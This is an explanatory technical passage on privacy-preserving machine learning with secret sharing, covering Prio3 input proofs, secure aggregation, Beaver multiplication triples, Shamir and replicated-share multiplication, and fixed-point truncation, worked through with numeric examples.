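Secret sharing does not stop a data owner from submitting invalid values. A hospital should enter 0 or 1 to record whether a patient died, but shares of 40,000 look exactly as random as shares of 0, and one such record could ruin a model trained on thousands of valid ones. The servers could test every entry x with secure multiplications, since x(x − 1) is zero only if x is 0 or 1. It takes less work to have the owner, who knows x, do the multiplication and prove that it did so correctly.

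Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, combined additive sharing with a proof of this kind. Barnes and colleagues specify a faster successor, Prio3. A simplified version for one entry, modulo 31, shows how the proof works.

1. The owner has x = 1 and picks two random numbers, say 4 and 9. It draws a line A that has height 4 at z = 0 and height x at z = 1, so A(z) = 4 − 3z. A second line, B, has height 9 at z = 0 and height x − 1 at z = 1, so B(z) = 9 − 9z.
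2. It multiplies the lines to get P(z) = 5 − z + 27z². At z = 1 this equals x(x − 1), so P(1) must be 0 if the entry is valid.
3. It sends the servers additive shares of x, of the two random numbers and of P's three coefficients.
4. The servers choose a random point that the owner can't predict, say z = 6. Each works out its own shares of A(6), B(6), P(6) and P(1), which takes no messages because they are all weighted sums with public weights. The servers then exchange these shares and get 17, 17, 10 and 0.
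5. They accept the entry because P(1) is 0 and 17 × 17 = 289, which is 10 modulo 31, the same as P(6).

If an owner submits x = 5, the true product equals 5 × 4 = 20 at z = 1, so the owner must send a different curve that passes through zero there. Two different curves of this kind meet in at most two points, and the owner goes undetected only if the servers happen to pick one of them. The chance of that here is at most 2 in 30 (the servers never pick z = 1, where A would reveal x). The smallest prime that Barnes and colleagues specify for Prio3 is just under 2^64, which would lower this limit to about one in nine billion billion.

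The servers learn nothing else about x. A(6) is 6x minus five times a random number, so every possible x is equally consistent with the 17 they see. The same is true of B(6).

The same test works for larger numbers, one bit at a time. An age up to 127 takes seven bits, with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The owner proves that each bit is 0 or 1, and the servers add up the weighted bits on their shares to get shares of the age. Changing the last weight from 64 to 57 lowers the largest possible age to 120.

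The proof doesn't show whether a valid entry is true. A hospital can still record a death as a survival or invent a patient aged 70. An attacker can also submit many valid but fake records so that a total covers only those records and one real person's, then subtract the fakes to recover that person's data. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) includes such fake-identity (Sybil) attacks among the security problems that operators must consider. The check protects the result only if all the servers carry it out honestly, although privacy needs just one honest server.

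Prio3 is mainly for statistics such as counts, averages and histograms, but it can also fit a linear regression. Each person submits shares of their measurements and of the products of those measurements. One set of totals is enough to calculate the best-fitting line, but not to train a neural network.

Two internet documents standardize this work. Barnes and colleagues' draft covers the cryptography, and Geoghegan and colleagues' covers the messages between clients and two servers. Engineers from Cloudflare Research, Mozilla and Divvi Up, a service for private statistics, started on the message protocol in February 2021, according to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force adopted it in March 2022. The group had planned to submit it for approval by December 2023.

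Neither the cryptographic draft nor the message protocol was a finished standard in the autumn of 2026. The Crypto Forum Research Group (CFRG) still had the cryptographic draft in last call for comments in July. Version 22, dated 14 August, states that it represents the group's consensus. The message protocol reached version 20 in October. Its working group had agreed on it, but it still needed a formal write-up and the resolution of some remaining issues, and it was waiting for a document it cites, presumably the cryptographic draft.

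### Adding up updates instead of training on shares

Servers can add shares without exchanging messages, and some systems need only addition. These systems are a form of federated learning in which the owners submit their updates (changes to the model's weights) as shares. The servers reveal only the total, which improves the model for the next round. Cryptographers call this secure aggregation.

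The owners now do the heavy computing, which is ordinary unprotected training, so this approach can handle much larger models. But the owners must take part in every round, and each needs complete rows because it trains alone. This approach also reveals more. Miao and colleagues point out that the central servers and all the owners see the combined update in every round, and that researchers have used such updates to attack the privacy of the training data. Servers that train entirely on shares can keep everything hidden until the final model, and they can keep that model in shares too.

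Secure aggregation can work with a single server if each pair of owners hides its updates with a random number that cancels out, as the servers did when they computed a new holder's share. Suppose phones A, B and C have the updates 5, 9 and 4, modulo 31. A and B agree on the random number 12, A and C on 20, and B and C on 7:

- A sends 5 + 12 + 20, which is 6.
- B sends 9 − 12 + 7 = 4.
- C sends 4 − 20 − 7, which is 8.

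The server adds 6, 4 and 8 and gets 18, the true total. But if C loses its connection before sending, the server gets 6 + 4 = 10, although the updates of A and B add up to 14, because C's random numbers, 20 and 7, are still in the sum.

Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google solved this in 2017 with Shamir sharing. The phones derive their random numbers from secret keys, and each phone splits its key into Shamir shares for the group before the round starts. If C disappears, the server collects enough shares of C's key from the remaining phones to rebuild it. The server then recalculates 20 and 7 and subtracts them from 10 to get −17, which is 14 modulo 31. The shares are small because a key takes only a few dozen bytes, even when an update contains millions of numbers.

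If C was only slow, its 8 arrives after the server has learned C's random numbers, so the server can remove them and read the update, 4. To prevent this, each phone adds one more random number of its own and splits that number's seed into Shamir shares as well. The other phones help the server rebuild a phone's key if its update didn't arrive, or its extra seed if it did, but never both. Rebuilding must require more than half of the phones. Otherwise a dishonest server could tell one half that C had dropped out and the other half that it hadn't, and collect both secrets.

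With two servers, a data owner sends one additive share of its update to each server and can then go offline without disrupting the protocol. If it drops out before sending both shares, the servers leave out its update.

Poisoned updates are harder to deal with. One owner can send an enormous update that outweighs everyone else's, and the usual defences find outliers by comparing individual updates, which the secrecy prevents. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes the median of the updates instead of their sum, and finds it by counting. For each weight in the model, the system proposes a value and every participant answers 1 if its own update is no larger and 0 otherwise. If more than half answer 1, the median is no larger than the proposed value and the search continues below it; otherwise it continues above it. With updates between −1 and 1 and a precision of 0.001, eleven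 proposed values are enough.

There is no central server. Small committees of participants compute on Shamir shares of the answers, replacing any answer other than 0 or 1 with 0 and adding up the results with noise in each total. Touat and colleagues tested the method with up to a million participants and designed it to withstand nearly a quarter of them being corrupt. A corrupt participant can still lie, but each false answer changes a count by at most one, however extreme the update behind it.

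## How can servers multiply numbers they cannot see?

A linear model makes a prediction by multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding up the results. In private training the servers hold both the measurements and the weights only as shares, so they must multiply one hidden number by another. Unlike addition, this requires the servers to exchange messages.

Suppose two servers hold a measurement x = 12 and a weight w = 5 in additive shares modulo 256. Server 1 has 200 and 90, and server 2 has 68 and 171. The product is

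(200 + 68) × (90 + 171) = 200 × 90 + 200 × 171 + 68 × 90 + 68 × 171.

Server 1 can calculate 200 × 90 and server 2 can calculate 68 × 171. Modulo 256 these are 80 and 108, which add up to 188 instead of 60. The missing 128 comes from the two middle terms (the cross-terms). Neither server can calculate those alone, because each multiplies a number from one server by a number from the other. If server 1 sent its 200 to server 2, server 2 could read the measurement.

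If the weights are public, each server can multiply by them using only its own shares, as with the weighted sums earlier. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) hides the input but not the model, so the servers multiply secrets together only between matrix multiplications, for example when they replace negative numbers with zero. This method doesn't work when the model's owner wants to keep the weights hidden.

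### Multiplying with a triple

*Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization* (Beaver, 1992) avoids the cross-terms by multiplying random numbers in advance and correcting the result later. Before the data arrive, the servers obtain shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. These shares are called a multiplication triple. Once the servers have shares of x and w, they calculate shares of the differences e = x − a and f = w − b. They then open e and f, which means they send each other those shares so that both servers know the two values.

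Since x = a + e and w = b + f,

xw = (a + e)(b + f) = c + e·b + f·a + e·f.

Both servers know e and f and hold shares of a, b and c. The right-hand side is therefore a weighted sum with public weights, so each server can calculate its share of the result without further messages.

| | Value modulo 256 | Server 1's share | Server 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 12 | 200 | 68 |
| w | 5 | 90 | 171 |
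| a | 33 | 100 | 189 |
| b | 70 | 15 | 55 |
| c = ab | 6 | 250 | 12 |
| e = x − a | 235 | 100 | 135 |
| f = w − b | 191 | 75 | 116 |

Modulo 256, 235 is the same as −21 and 191 is the same as −65, which makes the sums shorter:

- Server 1 calculates 250 − 21 × 15 − 65 × 100 + 21 × 65 = −5,200, which is 176.
- Server 2 calculates 12 − 21 × 55 − 65 × 189 = −13,428, which is 140.

The two results add up to 316, which is 60 modulo 256. Only server 1 adds e·f, because the total would include it twice if both servers added it.

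Opening e is safe because neither server knows a, which hides x just as a random digit hid the 7 in the earlier example. Neither server knows b either, and it hides w in the same way.

A triple can be used safely only once, because hiding two measurements with the same *a* would reveal the difference between them. A hospital needs a new seed for every record for the same reason. *ORQ* (2025), a system for analysing private databases, compares a triple to a one-time pad, a random key that is safe for only one message.

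Hiding the same value twice with the same random number reveals nothing new, because the servers open the same difference again. This helps a company that runs one fixed model for many customers. *CryptGNN* (2025), a system for private inference on data about linked items, uses one random matrix b for the model's weights in every request, so only the rest of the triple has to change.

Squaring a secret takes half the traffic of multiplying two secrets. If the servers hold shares of a and a², they open only e = x − a and calculate shares of x² = a² + 2e·a + e². Shuang Sun and Eleftheria Makri describe these square pairs in *SoK*, a 2025 survey of preprocessing.

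### Offline and online phases

Beaver was trying to reduce the number of rounds of messages. Servers can run any number of independent multiplications at the same time, but in a calculation such as x·w·v, the second multiplication can't start until the first has finished. In earlier protocols, each multiplication in such a sequence took several rounds. If each took three, ten in sequence took about 30. With Beaver's method, the servers multiply all the random numbers at once, in three rounds before the data arrive, and then need only ten rounds to open the differences.

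The servers still multiply secrets as many times as before, but they do so earlier, which is why they split the work into an offline phase, which makes the triples, and an online phase, which uses them up. Sun and Makri trace the fully separate offline phase to a 2009 protocol by Orlandi. That protocol took about 188 milliseconds to make a triple and 16 to use one.

De Viti and colleagues note in their *SoK* that servers can make triples in quiet hours and then answer quickly when a request arrives. That suits a hospital that needs a few predictions a day. A service that is busy around the clock can only answer requests as fast as it can make triples. In De Viti and colleagues' tests of matrix multiplication, the best protocol that tolerated cheating by all but one server was LowGear, which has an offline phase designed to make triples efficiently.

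### Multiplying Shamir shares

Servers with Shamir shares can multiply without triples if there are enough servers. Suppose three servers hold shares of the secrets 4 and 5, taken from the lines 4 + 3z and 5 + 2z, modulo 31. The corruption threshold t is 1, so any two shares of a secret rebuild it. Each server multiplies its own two shares.

| Server | Share of 4 | Share of 5 | Product modulo 31 |
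|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 18 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 28 |
| 3 | 13 | 11 | 19 |

The products lie on the curve (4 + 3z)(5 + 2z) = 20 + 23z + 6z², which equals the right answer, 20, at z = 0. But this curve is a parabola, so rebuilding it takes three shares. With the weights from the earlier example, 3 × 18 − 3 × 28 + 19 = −11, which is 20 modulo 31. If servers 1 and 2 treat their products as points on a line, they get 2 × 18 − 28 = 8, which is wrong.

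Multiplying two polynomials of degree t gives one of degree 2t, and 2t + 1 shares are needed to rebuild it. With five servers and a threshold t of two, any three servers can rebuild a stored secret, but all five must be online to multiply. Multiplying by a third secret would raise the degree to 3t, which would require seven servers.

The product curve also reveals too much. A server that saw all three products could work out the parabola and factor it into multiples of 4 + 3z and 5 + 2z. Server 1 knows that both its shares are 7, so it could then conclude that the secrets are 4 and 5, in either order.

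The servers need to replace the curve with a random line that has the same height at zero. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson did this with one protocol to randomise the curve and another to lower its degree. A decade later Gennaro, Rabin and Rabin, in *Simplified VSS and Fast-track Multiparty Computations with Applications to Threshold Cryptography*, combined both into a single step. Each server splits its product into new Shamir shares, using a random line of its own:

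| | Line | Point for server 1 | Point for server 2 | Point for server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From server 1 | 18 + 5z | 23 | 28 | 2 |
| From server 2 | 28 + 11z | 8 | 19 | 30 |
| From server 3 | 19 + 2z | 21 | 23 | 25 |

Each server then combines its three points with the weights 3, −3 and 1. Server 1 gets 3 × 23 − 3 × 8 + 21 = 66, which is 4 modulo 31. Servers 2 and 3 get 19 and 3. The three results lie on the line 20 + 15z, so any two of them are now enough to rebuild the product. For example, the results from servers 1 and 2 give 2 × 4 − 19 = −11, which is 20 modulo 31.

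The method works because the weights that combine the products into 20 also combine the three lines into a single line whose height at zero is 20. The secrets stay hidden because each server sees only one point on each of the others' lines, and one point gives no information about a line's height at zero. Each server sends one number to every other server, so three servers send six numbers per multiplication and eleven send 110.

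Degree reduction needs at least 2t + 1 servers, so t must be less than half of them, which means a majority must be honest. With two servers and a threshold of one, the servers hold only two of the three points needed to determine the parabola. Switching to another sharing scheme wouldn't help, because no protocol lets two servers that start with only shares multiply with information-theoretic security. They need either encryption or help from another party.

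### Three servers with replicated shares

With replicated sharing, three servers can compute all the cross-terms between them. *Efficient Protocols for Binary Fields in the 3-Party Honest Majority MPC Setting* (Savage and Thomson, 2024) presents the method as a three-by-three grid. If each secret has three pieces, the product of two secrets has nine partial products. Each partial product involves at most two of the three positions, and some server always holds the pieces at those positions.

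For example, the servers can multiply 7, shared earlier modulo 16 as the pieces 12, 9 and 2, by 3, whose pieces 5, 8 and 6 are given out in the same way.

- Server 1 calculates 12 × 5 + 12 × 8 + 9 × 5 = 201, which is 9.
- Server 2 calculates 9 × 8 + 9 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 142, which is 14.
- Server 3 calculates 2 × 6 + 2 × 5 + 12 × 6 = 94, which is 14.

The results add up to 37, which is 5 modulo 16, as is 7 × 3. Each server now has only one piece of the answer but needs two for the next multiplication, so it sends its piece to a neighbour.

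Each server has to disguise its piece of the product before sending it. Server 1 already knows two pieces of each secret, so if server 2 sent it the plain 14, server 1 could work out that the second secret is either 3 or 11. Each pair of servers therefore uses a random number that cancels out, as when they computed a new holder's share. Suppose the numbers are 4 for servers 1 and 3, 11 for servers 1 and 2, and 6 for servers 2 and 3. Server 1 adds 4 − 11 to its piece, server 2 adds 11 − 6, and server 3 adds 6 − 4. The pieces become 2, 3 and 0, which still add up to 5. Server 1 sends its 2 to server 3, server 2 sends its 3 to server 1, and server 3 sends its 0 to server 2. Server 1 learns nothing from the 3 because it doesn't know the 6 used to disguise it.

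Each server sends one number per multiplication. If each pair of servers starts with a common key, both can derive the same random numbers from it without communicating, but security then becomes computational. *High-Throughput Semi-Honest Secure Three-Party Computation with an Honest Majority* (Araki et al., 2016) introduced the method, with each server sending one bit to multiply two secret bits. The method works with any modulus, including 2^64, but it assumes semi-honest servers, because the others would not notice if a server added 1 to its piece before sending it.

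### Multiplying whole matrices

A prediction from 784 measurements requires 784 multiplications, but the servers need only the sum of the products. Servers with replicated shares can add up all their partial products before they disguise the result, so each still sends only one number. Servers with Shamir shares can likewise add up their 784 products and reduce the degree once. With triples, the servers have to open a difference for each of the 784 measurements and each of the 784 weights.

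| Method | Servers that can collude and learn nothing | Numbers each server sends to each other server for one product | The same for a sum of 784 products | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples with additive shares | All but one | 2 | 1,568 | Triples |
| Shamir with degree reduction | Fewer than half | 1 | 1 | None |
| Replicated, 3 servers | 1 | 1, to one neighbour only | 1, to one neighbour only | Keys shared by pairs of servers |

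De Viti and colleagues tested protocols on sums of 65,536 products. Among six protocols that assume semi-honest servers and an honest majority, the one that used replicated shares modulo a power of two was fastest and sent the least data.

Triples let the servers open far fewer numbers when they multiply matrices, because each entry is used in many products. Multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices X and W takes 2,097,152 individual products, and with a separate triple for each, every server would open about 4.2 million numbers. Instead, the servers can use a matrix triple, made of random matrices A and B and their product C. They open E = X − A and F = W − B, which takes only 32,768 numbers per server. *LRD-MPC* (2026) gives the procedure for any number of servers. Each server calculates its share of C + E·B + A·F, and one of them adds E·F. The formula is the same as for single numbers, except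 that the factors must stay in order.

Each entry of X appears in 128 products, but a single random number from A can safely hide it because the servers see the difference between the entry and that number only once.

### One step of private regression

Suppose a model uses two measurements to predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital. One patient had measurements (1, 2) and stayed 2 days, and another had measurements (3, 1) and stayed 9 days. The model's current weights are 2 and 1.

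Without secrecy, one training step starts with the model predicting 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 days and 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 days, so the errors are 2 and −2. To adjust each weight, the program multiplies each patient's error by the patient's measurement for that weight and adds the results. This gives 1 × 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 for the first weight and 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2 for the second. With a step size of ¼, the new weights are 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The predictions become 4 and 9.5, and the sum of the squared errors falls from 8 to 4.25.

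In SecureML, Mohassel and Zhang had two servers carry out the same calculation on shares:

1. Before the first step, the servers open the difference between the data table and a random table of the same size. They do this only once, because the data don't change during training.
2. They open the difference between the weights and new random numbers, then use a matrix triple to get shares of the predictions, 4 and 7.
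3. Each server subtracts its shares of the true stays from its shares of the predictions. This takes no messages and leaves shares of the errors, 2 and −2.
4. They open the difference between the errors and another set of random numbers. A second matrix triple gives them shares of −4 and 2.
5. Each server multiplies these shares by the public step size and subtracts the results from its shares of the weights. It also has to rescale the products, because multiplying two fixed-point numbers doubles the number of fractional bits.

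The weights and errors change at every step, so the servers need new random numbers for them each time. Both servers know which patients each step uses, but everything they open looks random.

In the online phase, each server does about twice the arithmetic of ordinary training. It computes two matrix products for every one in ordinary training, one involving E and one involving F. (Server 1 can avoid a third by adding F to its share of B before multiplying by E.) An ordinary training step takes two matrix products, so a private step takes four.

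Each server sends only slightly more numbers than the data table contains. In the earlier example, with 60,000 records and two passes through the data, each server sends 47.9 million numbers, 47 million of them to open the data table. Each step adds 784 numbers for the weights and 128 for the errors.

Three servers with replicated shares wouldn't have to open the data table. At each training step, each server would send 128 numbers for the predictions and 784 for the weight changes. That comes to about 855,000 numbers per server over the whole training run, not counting any messages for rescaling. Two servers send far more data for the same job, but their operators don't have to find a third organisation that everyone trusts not to collude.

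### Where triples come from

In SecureML's regression, two passes through the data use about 49 million prepared numbers per server, or 390 megabytes. With a separate triple for each multiplication, the servers would need about 188 million triples. Either way, someone has to make the triples without any server learning a or b.

Two servers can do this themselves. Each picks its own random shares of a and b, so only the shares of the product remain to be computed. That computation involves the same cross-terms as before. In the earlier example, server 1 has 100 and 15, server 2 has 189 and 55, and the cross-terms are 100 × 55 and 189 × 15.

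Homomorphic encryption lets them calculate the cross-terms. Server 2 encrypts its 55 and sends it to server 1. Server 1 can't read it, but it can multiply the ciphertext by 100 and add a random number, say 50. Server 2 decrypts the result and gets 5,550, which is 174 modulo 256, while server 1 records −50. The two numbers add up to the cross-term. For 189 × 15 they swap roles. If server 2 adds 61, server 1 gets 80 and server 2 records −61. Each then adds the product of its own two shares:

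- Server 1 gets 100 × 15 − 50 + 80 = 1,530, which is 250.
- Server 2 gets 189 × 55 + 174 − 61 = 10,508, which is 12.

These are the shares of c in the table above. (If the encryption scheme doesn't itself work modulo 256, the random numbers must be far larger than the products, or the decrypted totals would give hints about them.)

The servers can also use oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver gets one of them. The sender doesn't learn which one the receiver chose, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. Suppose server 1 holds 100 and server 2 holds 55, which is 32 + 16 + 4 + 2 + 1 in binary. For each of the eight bits of server 2's number, server 1 offers a new random number r and r plus 100 times the bit's place value. Server 2 takes the second message if its bit is 1 and the first if it is 0. Server 2 adds up what it received to get 100 × 55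 plus all the random numbers, and server 1 keeps the negative of their sum as its share. Triples of single bits need only two transfers, one in each direction, as in *Interflow* (2026), a system for private inference on small devices.

Mohassel and Zhang built both versions. Encryption sends much less data, but each server has to do about 188 million multiplications on ciphertexts in the example above. Oblivious transfer was faster overall because, after a small number of slow transfers, the servers can produce millions more with fast operations such as hashing. The running time of oblivious transfer depended much more on the network, while encryption took about as long between the US coasts as within one data centre.

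Both versions assume the two servers don't collude. They also make the system's security computational, even though the online phase uses only random numbers and ordinary arithmetic. For example, if server 2 could break the encryption on server 1's 15, it would know b = 70 and could then compute the weight, 5, from the opened f = −65.

A dealer can avoid this work by choosing a and b, multiplying them and sending out shares. The dealer doesn't need to see any data, and learns only how many multiplications the servers plan to do and how large the matrices are. But if it colludes with either server, they can read everything. A dealer who knows that a = 33 needs only the opened e = −21 to find x = 12. A dealer who listens in on the servers' connection can do the same, so the servers must encrypt their messages to each other even though those messages look random.

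The helper in Magara and colleagues' medical system is a dealer of this kind, run as a third server. The data owners can also act as dealers, as in Mohassel and Zhang's faster variant, if none of them colludes with a server. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) generates the triples inside protected hardware, so the data owners have to trust the chip. Its matrix protocol never exposes both A and B to a graphics processor. In all these cases the dealer must calculate c correctly, because a wrong c gives a wrong product, and semi-honest protocols don't check for that.

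Three or more servers with an honest majority can produce a, b and c without a dealer or encryption. In Beaver's original protocol, each server picks a random number and splits it into Shamir shares for the others. The servers add up the shares they hold to get shares of a, which nobody knows because everyone contributed to it. They make shares of b in the same way, then multiply a and b with an ordinary protocol for Shamir shares to get shares of c. A colluding majority could rebuild a and b, but it could also rebuild the data directly.

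## How do servers handle decimals, comparisons and activation functions?

Servers that hold shares compute with whole numbers, and so far they can only add and multiply them. Patients' temperatures and model weights, however, have decimals. A neural network also applies an activation function to the weighted sums in each layer, because without one its layers together could do no more than a single linear model. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the servers have to find out whether a number is negative without seeing it.

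Handling decimals, comparisons and activation functions accounts for most of the rounds of messages when servers run a neural network. One prediction in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* takes 2.6 million multiplications and 12,624 comparisons. The multiplications need no messages because the weights are public, while the comparisons use 36 of the 37 rounds.

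### Fixed-point numbers

A fixed-point number is a decimal stored as a whole number with an agreed number of fractional bits. With four fractional bits, the servers store 16 times the value, so 1.8125 becomes 29 and 1.875 becomes 30. Their sum, 59, stands for 3.6875. Their product, 29 × 30 = 870, is 256 times the true answer of about 3.3984, because it contains the factor 16 twice. To get back to four fractional bits, the servers must divide by 16 and drop the remainder, a step called truncation. This gives 54, which stands for 3.375.

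If the servers skipped truncation, the number of fractional bits would grow with each multiplication. With 13 fractional bits per number, a product of five numbers has 65, which is more than a 64-bit number can hold.

Ordinary programs avoid the problem by using floating-point numbers, which store a separate exponent for each value, but these are slow to compute with on shares. *SoK: Truncation Untangled* (2025), a comparison of rescaling methods by Christopher Harth-Kitzerow, Ajith Suresh and Georg Carle, reports that the best protocol for adding two floating-point numbers takes 49 rounds. Adding fixed-point numbers takes none.

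### Rescaling each share separately

Neither server sees the 870, so neither can divide it by 16 directly. Earlier systems multiplied decimals inside garbled circuits, which was slow. Mohassel and Zhang showed in SecureML that each server can rescale its own share without sending anything, and that the result is almost always right.

Server 1 divides its share by 16 and drops the remainder. Server 2 subtracts its share from 65,536 (the modulus), divides the result by 16, drops the remainder, and subtracts the quotient from 65,536.

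| Shares of 870 | Server 1 gets | Server 2 gets | Sum modulo 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 and 26,406 | 2,500 | 63,091 | 55 |
| 500 and 370 | 31 | 61,464 | 61,495 |

The correct answer is 54. The first pair of shares gives 55, an error of 1/16 in decimal terms. The second pair gives 61,495, which stands for about −253 instead of 3.4.

Two shares of a small positive number usually add up to that number plus 65,536. Dividing both shares by 16 then leaves a surplus of 65,536/16 = 4,096, which server 2's extra subtractions remove. Here, 500 and 370 add up to exactly 870, so there is no surplus, but server 2's subtractions still take off 4,096. Adding 4,096 back to 61,495 gives 55 modulo 65,536.

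This failure happens whenever server 1's share is smaller than the secret. The share is equally likely to be any number below 65,536, so a secret of 870 fails about once in 75 times. Larger secrets fail more often, and a larger modulus makes failures rarer.

Mohassel and Zhang's theorem bounds the risk for both positive and negative secrets. If the servers work modulo 2^l and the secret lies between −2^lx and 2^lx, where l is greater than lx + 1, the probability that the result is off by more than one unit is at most 2^(lx+1−l). In the example, l is 16 and the secret, 870, is below 2^10, so lx can be set to 10. The bound is then 2^−5, or 1 in 32, while the true probability is 1 in 75. Modulo 2^64, the bound for the same secret is 2^−53.

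Training involves many rescalings, although the servers can add up all the products in a weighted sum before they rescale the total. In Mohassel and Zhang's example, each step uses 128 records of 784 measurements, so the servers rescale 128 predictions and 784 weight changes. Over 1,000 steps, that makes 912,000 rescalings. With secrets of up to 32 bits, each rescaling fails with a probability of at most 2^−31, so the chance of any failure is at most about 1 in 2,400. Mohassel and Zhang give about 2^−12, or 1 in 4,096, which is a little too optimistic.

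Mohassel and Zhang also argue that a rescaling failure would do little harm because it would spoil only one measurement in one record. *High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020) reaches a different conclusion, reporting that failures become a practical concern in a job with more than seven billion secure multiplications. If rescaling fails on a prediction, the activation function brings the extreme value back into a normal range, and only that step suffers. If it fails on a weight update, the weight becomes a random number and training can't recover. In Mohassel and Zhang's example, 784 of the 912 rescalings in each step are of weight updates, so most failures would be harmful.

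The small rounding errors matter only if there are too few fractional bits. Mohassel and Zhang trained a linear model to tell handwritten zeros from other digits. With 13 fractional bits, its accuracy matched that of ordinary training almost exactly. With six, accuracy fluctuated during training, and with two it fluctuated more, but no run failed completely.

The method also depends on having exactly two shares, as *Spin* (2024) notes. Three shares of 870 might be 30,000, 20,000 and 16,406, which add up to 870 plus 65,536, or 50,000, 50,000 and 31,942, which add up to 870 plus twice 65,536. The surplus after dividing is 4,096 in the first case and 8,192 in the second, and no server knows which case applies. *CrypTen* (2021), a framework for any number of servers, describes a correction term for wrapping but omits it in practice because it is hard to compute and rarely needed.

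Three servers can instead rescale with a random number prepared in advance, as in ABY3, a system from 2018. Suppose the random number is 10,000, and the servers hold shares of it and of 10,000/16 = 625. They add 10,000 to the secret, 870, and open the disguised total, 10,870. They then divide this total by 16 to get 679 and subtract their shares of 625, which leaves them with shares of 54. This can fail as well, if adding the random number makes the total wrap around.

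Servers that hold Shamir shares need other protocols because they compute modulo a prime. Liu, Xie and Yu (2024) choose primes that are one less than a power of two, which makes rescaling and comparison efficient.

### Experiments that hid the failures

Some published accuracy figures accidentally left out these failures. *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, reports that the code of earlier systems used fixed numbers where the protocols require random ones. The recommended setting for Piranha, a system that runs on graphics processors, was 26 fractional bits modulo 2^64. If the whole part of a number takes another five bits, a product takes 62, and the formula allows a failure rate of up to one in two. Piranha's code always used 2^26 instead of a random number, and adding 2^26 to a positive 62-bit number never wraps around, so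 the failures did not appear.

With real random numbers, the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, fell from 69.63% to 12.74% on photographs in ten categories, where guessing gives 10%. Zhou and colleagues restored it to 69.62% by rescaling both numbers before multiplying them. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues point out that this gives the same result as multiplying first and rescaling afterwards, as is usual, with half as many fractional bits, so the fix amounts to using 13 fractional bits instead of 26.

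They then tested several rescaling methods with properly random numbers. One resembles the ABY3 method, except that the servers also hold shares of the random number's bits. The servers can tell whether the opened total wrapped around by comparing its top bit with the random number's top bit. This requires the secret to leave one bit of the modulus unused. Exact methods also correct the one-unit error, but they must compute on shares of bits.

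The table shows the smallest modulus at which each method matched or nearly matched the accuracy of the unprotected network, and how long three semi-honest servers took using that modulus. VGG-16 and ResNet50 are image-recognition networks, and ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs.

| Method | One-unit errors | Complete failures | Modulus | VGG-16 on ImageNet | ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 |
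|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each share separately | Yes | Yes, more often for larger numbers | 2^64 | 19.3 s | 8.1 s |
| Checking the top bit | Yes | Only if a number is too large | 2^32 | 8.8 s | 5.7 s |
| Exact | No | No | 2^32 | 9.5 s | 22.0 s |

Mohassel and Zhang's method takes the least work per rescaling, but it needs a modulus so large that the rest of the computation slows down. Checking the top bit was faster overall for both networks. The ImageNet accuracy was measured on only 128 images, so a loss of about a percentage point could have gone unnoticed.

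The model's owner can also keep the products small by training with weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. A ResNet50 trained this way nearly reached its normal accuracy modulo 2^32 with six fractional bits, even when the servers rescaled each share separately. No number of fractional bits was enough when the model was trained without weight decay.

### A dispute about the security proofs

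Li, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient 3PC for Binary Circuits with Application to Maliciously-Secure DNN Inference*, reported a hidden security issue in many rescaling protocols that use randomness. According to Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues, the rounding depends on the same random numbers that hide the secret.

Rounding can leak information about the secret, as the shares of 870 show. Server 1 holds 40,000, and because this is a multiple of 16, the result always rounds up. If the servers later open the result, 55, server 1 can work out that the secret was between 865 and 880. If a trusted third party had rounded up or down at random, the secret could have been anything from 864 to 895. Server 1 therefore learns slightly more than it would from the trusted party, which the usual definition of security forbids.

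Orca, another system for graphics processors, avoids the problem by taking the randomness for rounding from a separate source. *Curl*, by Santos, Mouris and colleagues, changes the definition instead. According to Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues, it describes the trusted party's job differently, and all the earlier protocols are secure under that description. The extra hint is only about the discarded digits, so whether this is good enough depends on how much those digits matter. A server can use the hint only if the servers open the rescaled value or something calculated from it.

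### Finding the sign by converting to bits

Modulo 16, the numbers 0 to 7 stand for themselves and 8 to 15 stand for −8 to −1, so a number is negative if its top binary digit is 1. The servers can't read this digit from their shares. If they hold 5 (0101 in binary) and 4 (0100), the secret is 9 (1001), which stands for −7. Both shares have a top digit of 0, but the secret's top digit is 1 because adding the lower digits produces a carry.

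To find the carry, the servers convert their additive shares into shares of bits. Each server splits every bit of its own share into two random bits whose XOR is the original, and sends one to the other server. The servers then use these shares to add the two binary numbers column by column. They can compute XOR without exchanging messages, but a carry requires AND, a multiplication of bits that uses a multiplication triple.

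For 64-bit numbers, going column by column takes 63 rounds. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues count as few as three rounds when servers process groups of columns in parallel and multiply several bits at once. Three servers with replicated shares can do most of the conversion without exchanging messages, because some of them already hold the same pieces. De Viti and colleagues note that this works only with semi-honest servers.

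In *Improved Primitives for MPC over Mixed Arithmetic-Binary Circuits*, Escudero, Ghosh and colleagues prepare random numbers that the servers hold both as additive shares and as shares of bits. If the random number is 12 and the secret is 9, the servers open 9 + 12 = 21, which is 5 modulo 16. They then subtract 12 from 5 in binary, using their shares of the bits of 12, to get shares of the bits of 9.

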